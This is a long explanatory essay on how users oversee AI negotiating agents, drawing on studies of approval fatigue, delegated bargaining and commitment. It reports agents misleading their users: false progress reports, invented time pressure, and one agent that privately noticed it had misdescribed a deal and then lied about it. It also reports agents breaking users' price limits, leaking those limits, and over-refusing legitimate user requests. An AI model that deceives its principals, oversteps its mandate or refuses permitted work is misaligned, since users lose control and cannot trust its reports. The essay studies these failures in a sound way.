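The experiment doesn't show how often edits served these purposes. The players used animal pseudonyms and met for a single session, so they had little relationship to protect, though they may have brought habits of fairness. The survey covered why they preferred an assistant, but not why they changed a particular offer. A negotiating agent could ask users for their reason after an override. If a user says they want to treat this seller generously, the agent can add that to the mandate, and the user won't need to edit later bids.

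The experiment also hid from players whether their counterparties were using AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) suggests that disclosing this could lower a player's earnings. In that study, 2,234 people divided 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal. Everyone was human, but the screen labelled some players as AI. In groups that mixed players labelled human and AI, those labelled AI earned about 18% less per round, mainly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined and, to a lesser extent, because other players left them out.

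The penalty was £0.148 a round when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, about the same as the £0.160 for an independent AI. If the other party can see that an agent is bargaining, the user may therefore have a financial reason to write some offers personally, even if the agent would write better ones. The two games are too different to subtract this penalty from the delegate's gain.

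### Approving without reading

Every control point takes some of the user's attention. Most of the evidence on what happens when that attention runs out comes from programming agents, which ask before they run a command or change a file. One of them is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they are approving.

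*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Asking them to supervise more can therefore make their supervision worse. In an example from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), one safety system sends a reviewer five requests a day and another sends five hundred. The reviewer can read all five from the first system, but by the three-hundredth routine request from the second is ready to approve anything, including a harmful request.

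According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most commands are safe, and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad, so the approval rate doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

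The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with the automated check. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safer. But he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claim that the check also resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

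For a negotiating agent, a careless answer changes when it is worth asking. In the earlier example of the $460 offer with collection on Thursday, the user gains $40 if they want the deal and loses $60 if they don't, and a question costs $5 of attention. That calculation assumed that the user always answers correctly. Suppose instead that they approve every good deal but catch only a share c of the bad ones. If p is the probability that they want the deal, asking is worth

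40p − 60(1 − p)(1 − c) − 5

With p at 0.7, accepting a deal without asking the user is worth $10. Asking is worth $23 if the user catches every bad deal, but only about $7 if they catch 13.6% of them. The user has to catch at least 28% of bad deals for asking to be worthwhile. Below that, the agent interrupts them and gets almost no protection.

People seem to read some requests more carefully than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but they also come up less often and cover more of the work. The bicycle buyer would probably do better to approve the concession plan and the final deal than to approve ten separate $10 increases. If a company's agents bargain with 30 suppliers over ten rounds, a buyer who has to approve every bid could face 300 requests.

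### Rules that only say "ask"

People who aren't programmers also approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve or reject every action still allowed 40% of these extra ones.

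Another group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 extra actions the agent carried out in this group.

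Fatigue from too many requests can't explain that difference, because the people with rules had fewer requests and approved more. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, or they assumed that a request had already passed some kind of check. The comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules, and that group saw requests only where they had written "ask" in their rules. Extra actions can also be welcome, and some people may have been glad of the insurance.

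The result still matters for a mandate. With "Never spend more than $460", the user decides in advance, while "Ask me before spending more than $450" leaves the decision for when the seller is waiting and the user may be busy. A designer who offers both should probably tell users that the ask-first rule protects them only if they read the question.

Agents that learn from approvals can make the problem worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people also approve when they are tired or short of time. The PTIME team planned to let the calendar agent act alone once its user had accepted enough suggestions of the same kind. If the user had accepted them without reading, the agent would have learned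 a rule the user didn't want.

Refusals are ambiguous too. A bicycle buyer who rejects a bid of $470 may want the agent to try $465 or to stop raising its bids. Salerno and colleagues recommend that users be able to reject one action without rejecting the whole approach, and to reject the approach without rejecting the action.

### From approving to interrupting

With experience, many people stop approving each step and watch for problems instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes this change among Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Over the same range, they also interrupted more often, from 5% of turns (the time from when the agent starts working until it stops) to about 9%.

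Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, not as a loss of interest. People who let the agent run need to step in when it goes wrong, which is rarely necessary if they approve every step. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

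These figures come from one company's product, used mostly for programming, and the company's own model classified the reasons. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The higher interruption rate doesn't show that they caught the right mistakes. In the August data, 25% of sessions began with permission checks switched off, and some of those users may not have been watching at all.

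Interrupting an agent works well in programming because users can reverse most of what it does. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took for outside developers were irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. A bid is similarly hard to reverse, because the seller has already read it by the time the user steps in. Users who want to supervise a negotiation by interrupting it therefore also need to set a firm price limit, and preferably to approve any deal before the agent accepts it.

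### Telling the agent to deceive

Careless approvals mostly hurt the user, but users can also use their influence against the counterparty by telling the agent to bluff, hide information or fake anger. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked people in the United States how likely they would be to authorise each of 17 tactics, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). The table gives the range of averages across their three studies.

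| Type of tactic | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Hide your real bottom line | 5.1–5.2 |
| Tough bargaining | Open with a demand far above what you hope for | 5.0–5.2 |
| Positive emotion | Express sympathy for the opponent | 4.9–5.2 |
| Misrepresentation | Exaggerate how good your alternatives are | 3.5–3.8 |
| Negative emotion | Show anger to win a concession | 3.2–3.7 |

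Mell and colleagues combined withholding, misrepresentation and negative emotion into a single deception score, although these are very different behaviours. An agent that hides the user's $500 ceiling is doing its job, because a seller who knew the ceiling would soon get $500. An agent that invents a rival seller offering a similar bicycle for $420 is lying. People accepted hiding information much more readily than lying.

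In the first study, 741 people imagined an important negotiation, such as buying a house. Those who imagined programming an agent to negotiate had an average deception score of 4.17, compared with 3.86 for those who imagined negotiating in person. The second study, with 173 people, found a similar difference, 4.00 against 3.74, but the sample was too small for the difference to be significant. An agent may make deception easier because the user doesn't have to tell the lie personally.

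Among people who imagined negotiating in person, the more experienced were more willing to deceive. Experience made no clear difference among those who imagined programming an agent, because beginners in that group were also fairly willing. In the second study, people whose past negotiations had been unpleasant were more willing to deceive than others with the same amount of experience.

In the third study, 190 people gave instructions to an agent that would supposedly negotiate for them. They then spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with what they believed was another participant's agent, and could revise their instructions afterwards. The researchers had designed four opponents, each combining tough or fair offers with nice or nasty language. None of the opponents lied or withheld information.

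The average deception score fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after people faced a fair opponent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 after they faced a tough one. The two changes differed significantly, but the rise alone was not statistically significant, so the clearer finding is that a fair opponent made people more honest. Whether the opponent was polite or rude had no reliable effect. People who had faced a tough opponent became more willing to deceive even after the researchers adjusted for points earned, so losing does not seem to be the whole explanation.

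Research is mixed on whether agents make people behave worse. Mell and colleagues contrast their results with a 2018 study by de Melo and colleagues, in which people who programmed an agent treated others more fairly than people who negotiated directly. De Melo's participants specified a response to every possible offer, while Mell's approved or rejected general tactics. Writing out each response may make people think about how they are treating the other side, and a general permission to "exaggerate alternatives" may be easier to excuse.

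*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the way people give instructions matters. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A human broker, for example, might refuse a user's instruction to invent a rival seller. Köbis and colleagues found that prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the machines' compliance with dishonest instructions but usually did not eliminate it.

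The designer of a bargaining agent can leave some of these tactics out of the mandate. The bicycle buyer needs a setting for how firmly the agent holds its price, but not one for inventing other sellers. The agent should keep the buyer's maximum price secret by default. Since written prohibitions don't always work, a separate program could also check each outgoing message and block any mention of a rival offer that the user hasn't entered with a source.

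The timing of the instructions may matter too. A user who has just lost $30 to a hard bargainer may allow the agent harsher tactics next time, and the agent will use them on a seller who had nothing to do with the loss. The designer could ask about tactics once, during setup, and have any later loosening of those limits take effect the next day. Mell and colleagues did not test such a delay, but the changes they measured came right after a ten-minute negotiation and may not last.

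## What goes wrong when users have too little influence?

If users can't step in, the agent has only its mandate to go by, and its users may never learn what a better agent would have got for them. The advantage is that they can't spoil a good bid or approve a dangerous one without reading it.

### A market where nobody could step in

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco traded their belongings through agents in December 2025. The company's model, Claude, first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what style. Everyone had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting their users or asking them to approve a deal. Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents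 this way in the real world.

The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods. These deals came from one of four markets that Anthropic ran at the same time. In that market and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees did not know what the difference was.

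Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku whether it was buying or selling. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. The agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the average price gap may come from better matches rather than better haggling.

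People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. They rated the deals as equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. The rankings are weak evidence, because the preference would be statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had agreed. People were also comparing whole bundles of goods, and getting the right snowboard may matter more than a few dollars. But they could see the results of all four markets when they made these comparisons, while an ordinary user sees only one.

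### Losses the user cannot see

Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent pays $480 when a better agent would have paid $440. The price looks good to the user, who set a ceiling of $500 and can't see the seller's $400 minimum or what a better agent would have paid. A user who can't see a loss has no reason to override the agent, even with a veto, a pause button and an editable concession plan. Designers therefore can't conclude from rare overrides that the agents are doing well.

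One employee in Project Deal ended up with the same model of snowboard they already owned. A request for approval would probably have stopped that purchase, because the employee knew what they owned. It would have done less for the seller of the $38 bicycle, who had no way of knowing that another agent could get $65 for it. Approval lets users catch mistakes they already have the information to recognise, but to catch a poor price, the seller would also have needed to know what similar bicycles had sold for.

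Nobody knew the true limits of the buyers and sellers in Project Deal, so Anthropic could compare its models only with each other. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, sets both sides' limits, so it can measure how much of the range between them an agent wins for its user. A score of 1 is the best possible deal for the user, and 0 is the worst acceptable one. Four models bargained as buyers against a seller run by Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but the average scores were close to zero, which on the bicycle's range means paying almost $500.

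Microsoft also scored how diligently each agent worked, for example whether it gathered information and made counteroffers. GPT-4.1 did badly on both diligence and outcome in 95% of purchases. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained diligently but still got a poor price in about 90%. Newer models may do better, but users still won't be able to tell whether a price was good by reading the log of a diligent negotiation.

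Better instructions have had limited benefits. When Microsoft explicitly told the agents to push for the best outcome for their users, GPT-5.4's score as a buyer rose by 0.12, which would be $12 on the bicycle, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. In Project Deal, employees who asked for hard bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. After adjusting for those prices, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions for sellers. It found none for buyers either.

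A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had employees' agents trade books. It too found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. After a five-minute chat, the agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their users' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users. Users could help with this by staying available.

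### What an involved user adds

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested how much users gain from being involved in a negotiation. They built PRESENT, a framework that runs the same negotiation with and without a user. The main comparison covers 11,200 runs across seven games and eight models, with the same model bargaining for both sides. In half the runs, both agents had only a written description of what their users wanted. In the other half, one side had a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who gave guidance at the start, answered the agent's questions and had to approve the final deal.

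Two further versions reduced the user's involvement. In one, the user answered every message with a neutral reply such as "I'll leave it to you". In the other, the user participated fully in the opening consultation and then became just as passive.

| The user's part | Change in payout | Agent misled its user | Agent's misconduct toward the counterparty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, written instructions only | – | – | 2.6% |
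| Present but passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening consultation only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Involved throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The payout figures are percentages of the highest average payout that either side reached in the same game. In one game, a bicycle sale, the seller needs at least $650 and the buyer will pay at most $750. An involved user gained 12.4% there, which is between $6 and $12 if nearly all the sales went through.

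The gain was largest in two simple negotiations over money, at 35.8% for agreeing on the price of a single good and 25.9% for dividing $100. It was 19.2% for a service contract and only 1.4% for a used car. There was no significant gain in CaSiNo, where two campers divide food, water and firewood, or in Deal or No Deal, where two players divide books, hats and balls. These are the games in which the players value the items differently, so a trade can benefit both.

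In the other five games, a better price for one side is a worse price for the other, so the involved user won money mostly from a counterparty whose own user was absent. If both users took part, much of the gain might cancel out. For the bicycle with the lock and the pick-up day, the result suggests that a user's involvement would do more to lower the price than to reveal that the lock is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

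Seven of the eight models gained between 9.6% and 19.0% on average. The eighth, Claude Sonnet 5, gained an average of 1.7%, which was not significant. It earned more in three games but less in three others, including 22.9% less on the service contract.

Agents bargained harder when the user was involved. They made more demanding opening offers on average, conceded in smaller steps and sent 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. They don't seem to have gained from learning more about the user's preferences. In a follow-up with four of the models, the gain was 24.0% when the agent had to ask for those preferences and 24.2% when it also received them directly.

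The simulated user supplied tactics as well as preferences. In one transcript from the camping game, it told its agent to open with a "strong but negotiable" proposal and to give up water before food or firewood. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a second language model advise on bargaining. A real bicycle buyer who has never haggled may have little to add beyond "try to get it for $430". The size of the gain also depended on which model played the user. In the game of dividing $100, the gain across three agent models was 24.9% with GPT-5.6 Terra as the user and 10.8% with Claude Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 was more useful in the bicycle sale. In the chip-trading experiment with an adviser, a coach and a delegate, real people who kept the final say hardly improved their results.

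If the benefit does carry over to real users, designers can get much of it by consulting the user once, before a seller is waiting. This opening consultation alone produced about half of the full gain in the main experiment and more than three-quarters in the follow-up (18.6% out of 24.0%). Keeping the user in the conversation produced no gain when the user only ever said "go ahead."

### Wishes that become demands

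An involved user can also lose control over how the agent presents their wishes. Pan and colleagues use the term "preference hardening" for cases where an agent tells the counterparty that its user's preference is a fixed requirement. This happened in 2.9% of runs with written instructions and 17.4% of runs with an involved user. In one run, the user said that a goal was flexible and asked the agent not to turn it into a minimum, but the agent still called it "non-negotiable" in its message to the other side.

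Pan and colleagues do not count this as misconduct, because claiming to have no room to move is an old and sometimes legitimate bargaining tactic, which the economist Thomas Schelling analysed in 1956. But it did little for the users here, since the typical correlation between hardening and payout across the models was only 0.08.

A bicycle buyer with too little influence over the agent could lose a deal they would have accepted. Suppose the buyer says that $430 would be nice, and the agent writes that $430 is the most they can pay. A seller who needs $450 may give up, even though the buyer would have paid $500. An interface can reduce this risk by storing the target and the limit separately and checking outgoing messages for any that present the target as the limit. The user should also be able to see those messages, because the list of bids would not show that the agent had misstated the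 limit.

### False reports to the user

The agent misled the user at least once in 14.3% of the games with an involved user. In 13.0% of games it misreported the state of the negotiation or left out an important alternative. In 3.3% it claimed to have done something it had not done, such as sending a counteroffer, and in 2.5% it invented time pressure. One agent said it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no such time limit.

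| Model | Change in payout | Misled its user | Misconduct toward the counterparty, without a user | Misconduct toward the counterparty, with a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.0% | 50.0% | 3.4% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | +17.6% | 6.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +16.7% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | +16.6% | 15.9% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +15.3% | 15.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
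| GPT-5.6 Luna | +13.3% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.7% | 16.3% | 4.9% | 8.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 raises the average considerably because it misled its user in half of its games. The other seven models average about 9%. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged what counted as misleading, and its labels agreed well, though not perfectly, with those of a researcher who had labelled 20 negotiations by hand.

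Misconduct toward the counterparty rose from 2.6% of games to 5.5%. Most of it was false statements about the negotiation itself. For example, an agent said the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. Negotiations with a user last longer and so leave more room for such errors, but the extra length explains only about a third of the difference.

Every type of misconduct had practically no correlation with the agent's own payout. Misconduct could also occur without any substantive input from the user. In one run, the user replied only "I'll leave it to you", and the agent promised to make a counteroffer, accepted the existing offer instead and then blamed "the system".

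### Approving a deal on the agent's word

A user who has to approve every deal can still approve a bad one, because users usually approve a description written by the agent. The user may have read only this summary, even though the agent has read everything the seller wrote. *Loyal Agents* (2026) places such problems in principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation when the two parties' interests conflict and one knows more than the other.

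Transcripts that Pan and colleagues published show what an approval step can and can't catch. In one game of Deal or No Deal, the other side offered the user both hats. The agent reported that the user would get both hats and the ball, and the user told it to accept. The agent then noted in its private reasoning that it had misdescribed the offer. Instead of admitting this, it told the user that the system was asking for confirmation of a different deal. The software had attached the recorded terms to the request, so the user saw that the ball was missing and refused.

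In a game about dividing $100, the user told the agent to offer $42 and to accept the other side's demand for $43 only if they rejected that offer. The agent accepted $43 immediately. It told the user that the other side had "held firm", and the user approved. The recorded terms could not reveal this time that the agent had misreported the bargaining, because the terms themselves were correct.

The same could happen with the bicycle. The user tells the agent to try $455 before accepting $460, but the agent accepts $460 and falsely reports that the seller turned down $455. The approval screen shows the right price, and $460 is well below the user's ceiling. Like the employees with weaker agents in Project Deal, the user has lost something but sees no sign that anything is wrong.

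Suppose the user reads every request with perfect care. For the earlier $460 offer, which the user has a 70% chance of wanting, accepting without asking is worth $10 and asking is worth $23. Now suppose the agent misdescribes 13% of deals, and the user approves any unwanted deal it misdescribes. If the false reports fall evenly on wanted and unwanted deals, asking is still worth about $21. If they all fall on unwanted deals, 43% of those get through and asking is worth about $15. At Haiku's misreporting rate of 46%, false reports could cover every unwanted deal. Asking would then be worth $5, which is less than the $10 from accepting without asking.

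Pan and colleagues removed the approval step in their follow-up experiment. The share of games in which agents misled their users fell from 13.4% to 4.3%, probably because the agents had fewer occasions to report anything. The payout gain barely changed, at 22.5% without approval and 24.0% with it, so most of the gain evidently came from the user's earlier guidance. This suggests that an approval step can't make up for a lack of earlier guidance. It is a poor argument for dropping approval in real purchases, where the user may have forgotten to mention something important.

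Letting the user read the whole negotiation did not make the agents more truthful, and they misled these users in 13.9% of games. That figure counts false statements, but a user with the transcript has a chance of spotting them. Few people will read forty messages to check a summary, so the software should pick out the relevant ones. A bargaining agent's approval screen could use ordinary code to show the last few offers on each side, as AP2 does for the final order. The bicycle buyer would then see that the agent never sent a bid of $455.

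### People who bargain for others

Human negotiators also behave differently when the people they represent are involved. Pan and colleagues designed their experiment with research on this effect in mind, and cite studies in which the presence of those people affected a representative's strategy and the amount of improper conduct. Orly Ben-Yoav and Dean Pruitt called accountability to constituents "a two-edged sword" in the title of a 1984 study. The phrase fits PRESENT, since agents with a user both earned more and misbehaved more.

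In 2020, Hillie Aaldering, Alfred Zerres and Wolfgang Steinel linked unethical bargaining to constituency norms, the standards of the group a negotiator answers to. According to the title of their paper, these norms work through moral disengagement, in which people excuse conduct they would normally condemn. A union negotiator whose members expect toughness might tell themselves that lying to the employer is part of the job.

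This explanation does not easily apply to PRESENT. A user who says only "I'll leave it to you" expresses no norm, but misconduct toward the counterparty still rose from 2.6% to 3.7%. Pan and colleagues leave the cause open. Language models may have learned from human writing how representatives behave in front of their clients. Or they may simply make more mistakes when keeping track of two conversations, which would explain why false statements about the negotiation were the most common kind of misconduct toward counterparties.

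How a user can improve agents' conduct depends on what causes it. If agents respond to expectations as people do, telling them that honesty matters more than the last $10 could help. If they are confused, that instruction will help less than a reliable record of offers that they have to consult before writing to anyone.

### Agents that don't follow the mandate

Users can also have too little influence when the design gives them plenty of control in principle. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether agents respect the limits their users set. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, gives each agent a mandate much like the bicycle buyer's. The agent may accept some deals alone, must ask the user about others and must refuse the rest. A simple program plays the user, answers the agent's questions and, in 30% of the situations, tightens the limit in the third turn.

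Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 scenarios each. Depending on the model, agents accepted a deal that needed approval, or shared a protected document, without asking in 2–23% of scenarios. After the user had tightened a limit, 13% of the deals met the old limit but not the new one. For example, a bicycle buyer might lower the maximum price from $500 to $460 in good time, and the agent might still pay $480.

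Many agents kept to the limit but revealed it to the counterparty, in anywhere from 2% to 80% of scenarios. Liu's counterparty then offers exactly that amount and refuses to move. In a check with a simple rule-based agent, one sentence revealing the limit reduced the user's share of the available gain from 0.70 to 0. This counterparty is harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit such a disclosure, so users' real losses are probably smaller.

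Overall, 48% of the agreements broke at least one of the duties of loyalty, obedience and confidentiality that Liu took from the law on human agents. The best model handled 75% of scenarios correctly and the worst 6%, compared with 92% for a careful rule-based program. Liu did not test the leading commercial models and switched off extended reasoning in most of the others, so the best agents on the market may do better. Their users still cannot tell from a completed deal whether the agent respected the mandate.

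Ordinary code can enforce part of a user's instructions. Liu tested a program that checked every binding step on one model, and it removed nearly all the unauthorised deals. The same check could hold a bicycle-buying agent to a new price ceiling as soon as the user saves it. Liu's check did not stop the agent from revealing the limit in a message, which would require a separate filter on what the agent writes.

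An agent can also err by refusing its own user's requests. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models, each representing a user while another language model pressed it for secrets and concessions. Its benchmark, PrincipalBench, counts both giving in to that pressure and refusing a legitimate request from the user as harm. Nine models did harm in at most 20% of cases, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 54–75%, mostly through refusals. For example, an agent might decline to summarise a user's own notes because it treats them as confidential.

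Li and Shi wrote a set of rules telling agents to treat the counterparty as a stranger who may be manipulating them. The rules helped some of the better models but worsened the three that refused too often. They also caused a new error, in which an agent mistook its user for the counterparty. The agent refused 9 of 12 requests designed to provoke this error. With the same rules, it refused 3 when the software labelled each message with its sender.

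Making agents more guarded tended to make them less cooperative with their users. Li and Shi tried several kinds of prompting and training, and none achieved both few leaks and few refusals. They consider this a structural limit, although testing a handful of methods on a 75-item benchmark can't rule out a better method. They also cite a related trade-off at Anthropic, which found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. Without that training, Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

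For a user who wants to override the agent, the labels showing who wrote each message matter most. "Accept $470" is a legitimate instruction from the user but an attempt at manipulation from the seller. An agent that can't tell them apart risks either obeying the seller or ignoring the user. The software therefore has to label each message's source in a way the seller can't imitate.

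## What does a right to override do to the other side?

A seller who negotiates with an agent has to work out whether the agent or its user is deciding. Even if the user never steps in, a seller who knows that the user can raise the agent's price limit may hold out for a higher price, and one who knows that the user can cancel a deal may charge more to cover the risk.

### The advantage of being unable to concede

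Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Refusing to pay more may not work, because the seller may expect the buyer to give in. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Paying more could now gain them at most $4,000 and would cost them the $5,000. A seller who knows about the bet and has no other buyer does best to accept $16,000.

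A representative with fixed instructions can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling describes a buyer's agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent has no power to exceed that limit, and nobody can change it in time.

Suppose the user lets the bicycle agent pay at most $430. The seller's minimum is $400, so selling at $430 gains the seller $30 over not selling. If the seller believes that the limit is fixed, the seller is better off accepting $430.

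If the seller knows that the user can raise the limit to $500, the seller may gain by refusing an offer of $430. Accepting it gains the seller a certain $30. Asking for $480 gains $80 if the user gives in and nothing if the user leaves, which is better on average when the chance that the user gives in is above 30/80, or 37.5%. If the seller can refuse $430 now and still accept it tomorrow, the seller risks almost nothing by holding out, and a much smaller chance is enough.

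Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. The sign protects the driver, because there is no point in threatening someone who can't open the truck. Similarly, a user who can't raise the agent's limit is safe from a seller's pressure to raise it.

A fixed limit may be too low. If this seller needed $440, an agent limited to $430 would lose a sale that both sides wanted. Suppose the user thinks the seller's minimum is equally likely to be any amount from $400 to $500. An agent that offers only $430 would buy the bicycle 30% of the time and gain the user $70 each time, or $21 on average. The best fixed offer is $450, with an average gain of $25. But the user would also gain $25 on average if the two sides met halfway between the seller's minimum and $500, and no sale would fall through. A fixed limit is therefore most useful to a user who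 has a good idea of the seller's minimum or who would otherwise do worse than an even split.

Both sides can also commit at once. If the seller's agent cannot go below $450 and the buyer's cannot go above $430, they make no deal and lose the whole $100. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post, each bound by a final offer as soon as they sign it. They may discover too late that their offers are incompatible. Two users who fix their agents' limits before the first message are in the same position.

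In experiments, people who can commit to a minimum demand ask for less than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide €12. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. Without a deal, the proposer got €2 and the other player got nothing. In one version, the second player could first commit to rejecting anything below a chosen amount. In theory, the second player should have demanded €10, leaving the proposer the same €2 they would get without a deal. Second players instead demanded about half of the €12, or a little more.

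When both players could commit at the same time, both also tended to ask for half. By the later rounds, players captured nearly all the possible gains in both versions with commitments, but deals still often failed in the version without them. A shared idea of a fair split may have kept people out of deadlock. Agents designed only to get the best price might not have this restraint.

### What the seller has to see

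A limit cannot influence a seller who doesn't know about it. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates this with a small game. The first player makes either a low or a high offer. If the second player accepts the low offer, the first gets $5 and the second gets $1. If the second player accepts the high offer, the first gets $1 and the second gets $5. A rejection leaves both with nothing. A second player who bargains in person will accept $1 rather than get nothing, so the first player makes the low offer.

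Now suppose the second player hires an agent who earns a fee only by rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. If the first player can read this contract, they make the high offer, and the second player gets $5 minus the cost of the agent. If they can't read it, then for all they know the agent has orders to accept anything. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) showed that under certain conditions, such as the agent and the employer having the same preferences over income and effort, a hidden contract cannot serve as a commitment. The game then has the same Nash equilibria (outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing only its own plan) as it would without an agent.

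Koçkesen and Ok argue that a hidden contract can still work if the first player sees that the other side has hired an agent. Hiring costs money, and nobody would pay an agent to accept $1 when they could accept it themselves. The first player should therefore conclude that the agent has tough instructions.

This reasoning fits software poorly. People use a bicycle-buying agent to save time, and it may cost them almost nothing, so a seller who meets one learns little about its instructions. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that nobody renegotiates the contract once the game has started, while a user can change a limit at any moment. Other models are more favourable to hidden instructions. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, find that the value of such instructions depends partly on whether the bargaining is repeated and how likely the other side is to learn of them. If a company's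 purchasing agent has walked away from a hundred suppliers rather than exceed its budget, other suppliers may believe the limit is firm without seeing the budget.

For a single bicycle, the seller needs evidence of both the limit and how hard it is to change. The agent's word is weak evidence, since agents sometimes present a flexible preference as fixed. A signed payment mandate could prove that the agent has authority to spend $430, but not that the user won't sign another for $480 two minutes later.

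Delay in changing an agent's instructions can restore some of the commitment. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* models a seller whose intermediary can interrupt the talks to get new instructions. Because this takes time, the seller keeps some of the benefit of delegating, though less in markets where people can find other trading partners efficiently. A user with a phone can send new instructions in seconds, so a designer who wants a firm limit would have to add a delay, for example by making increases to the limit take effect the next morning.

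A charge for raising the limit would also work, if it is large enough. If the charge is $40, the user would still raise the limit for any price below $460, so the seller could hold out for nearly that much. The charge must be at least $70 to make $430 the most the user is willing to pay. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models bargaining in which the power to commit comes from the cost of conceding.

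The company that runs the agent would have to enforce the delay or charge. Schelling warned that a seller facing the $16,000 bet could pay the third party to cancel it. Similarly, a user who persuades customer support to lift the delay never had a fixed limit. For most users the delay isn't worth having, because it also stops them from correcting a limit they set too low by mistake.

### How a veto raises the price

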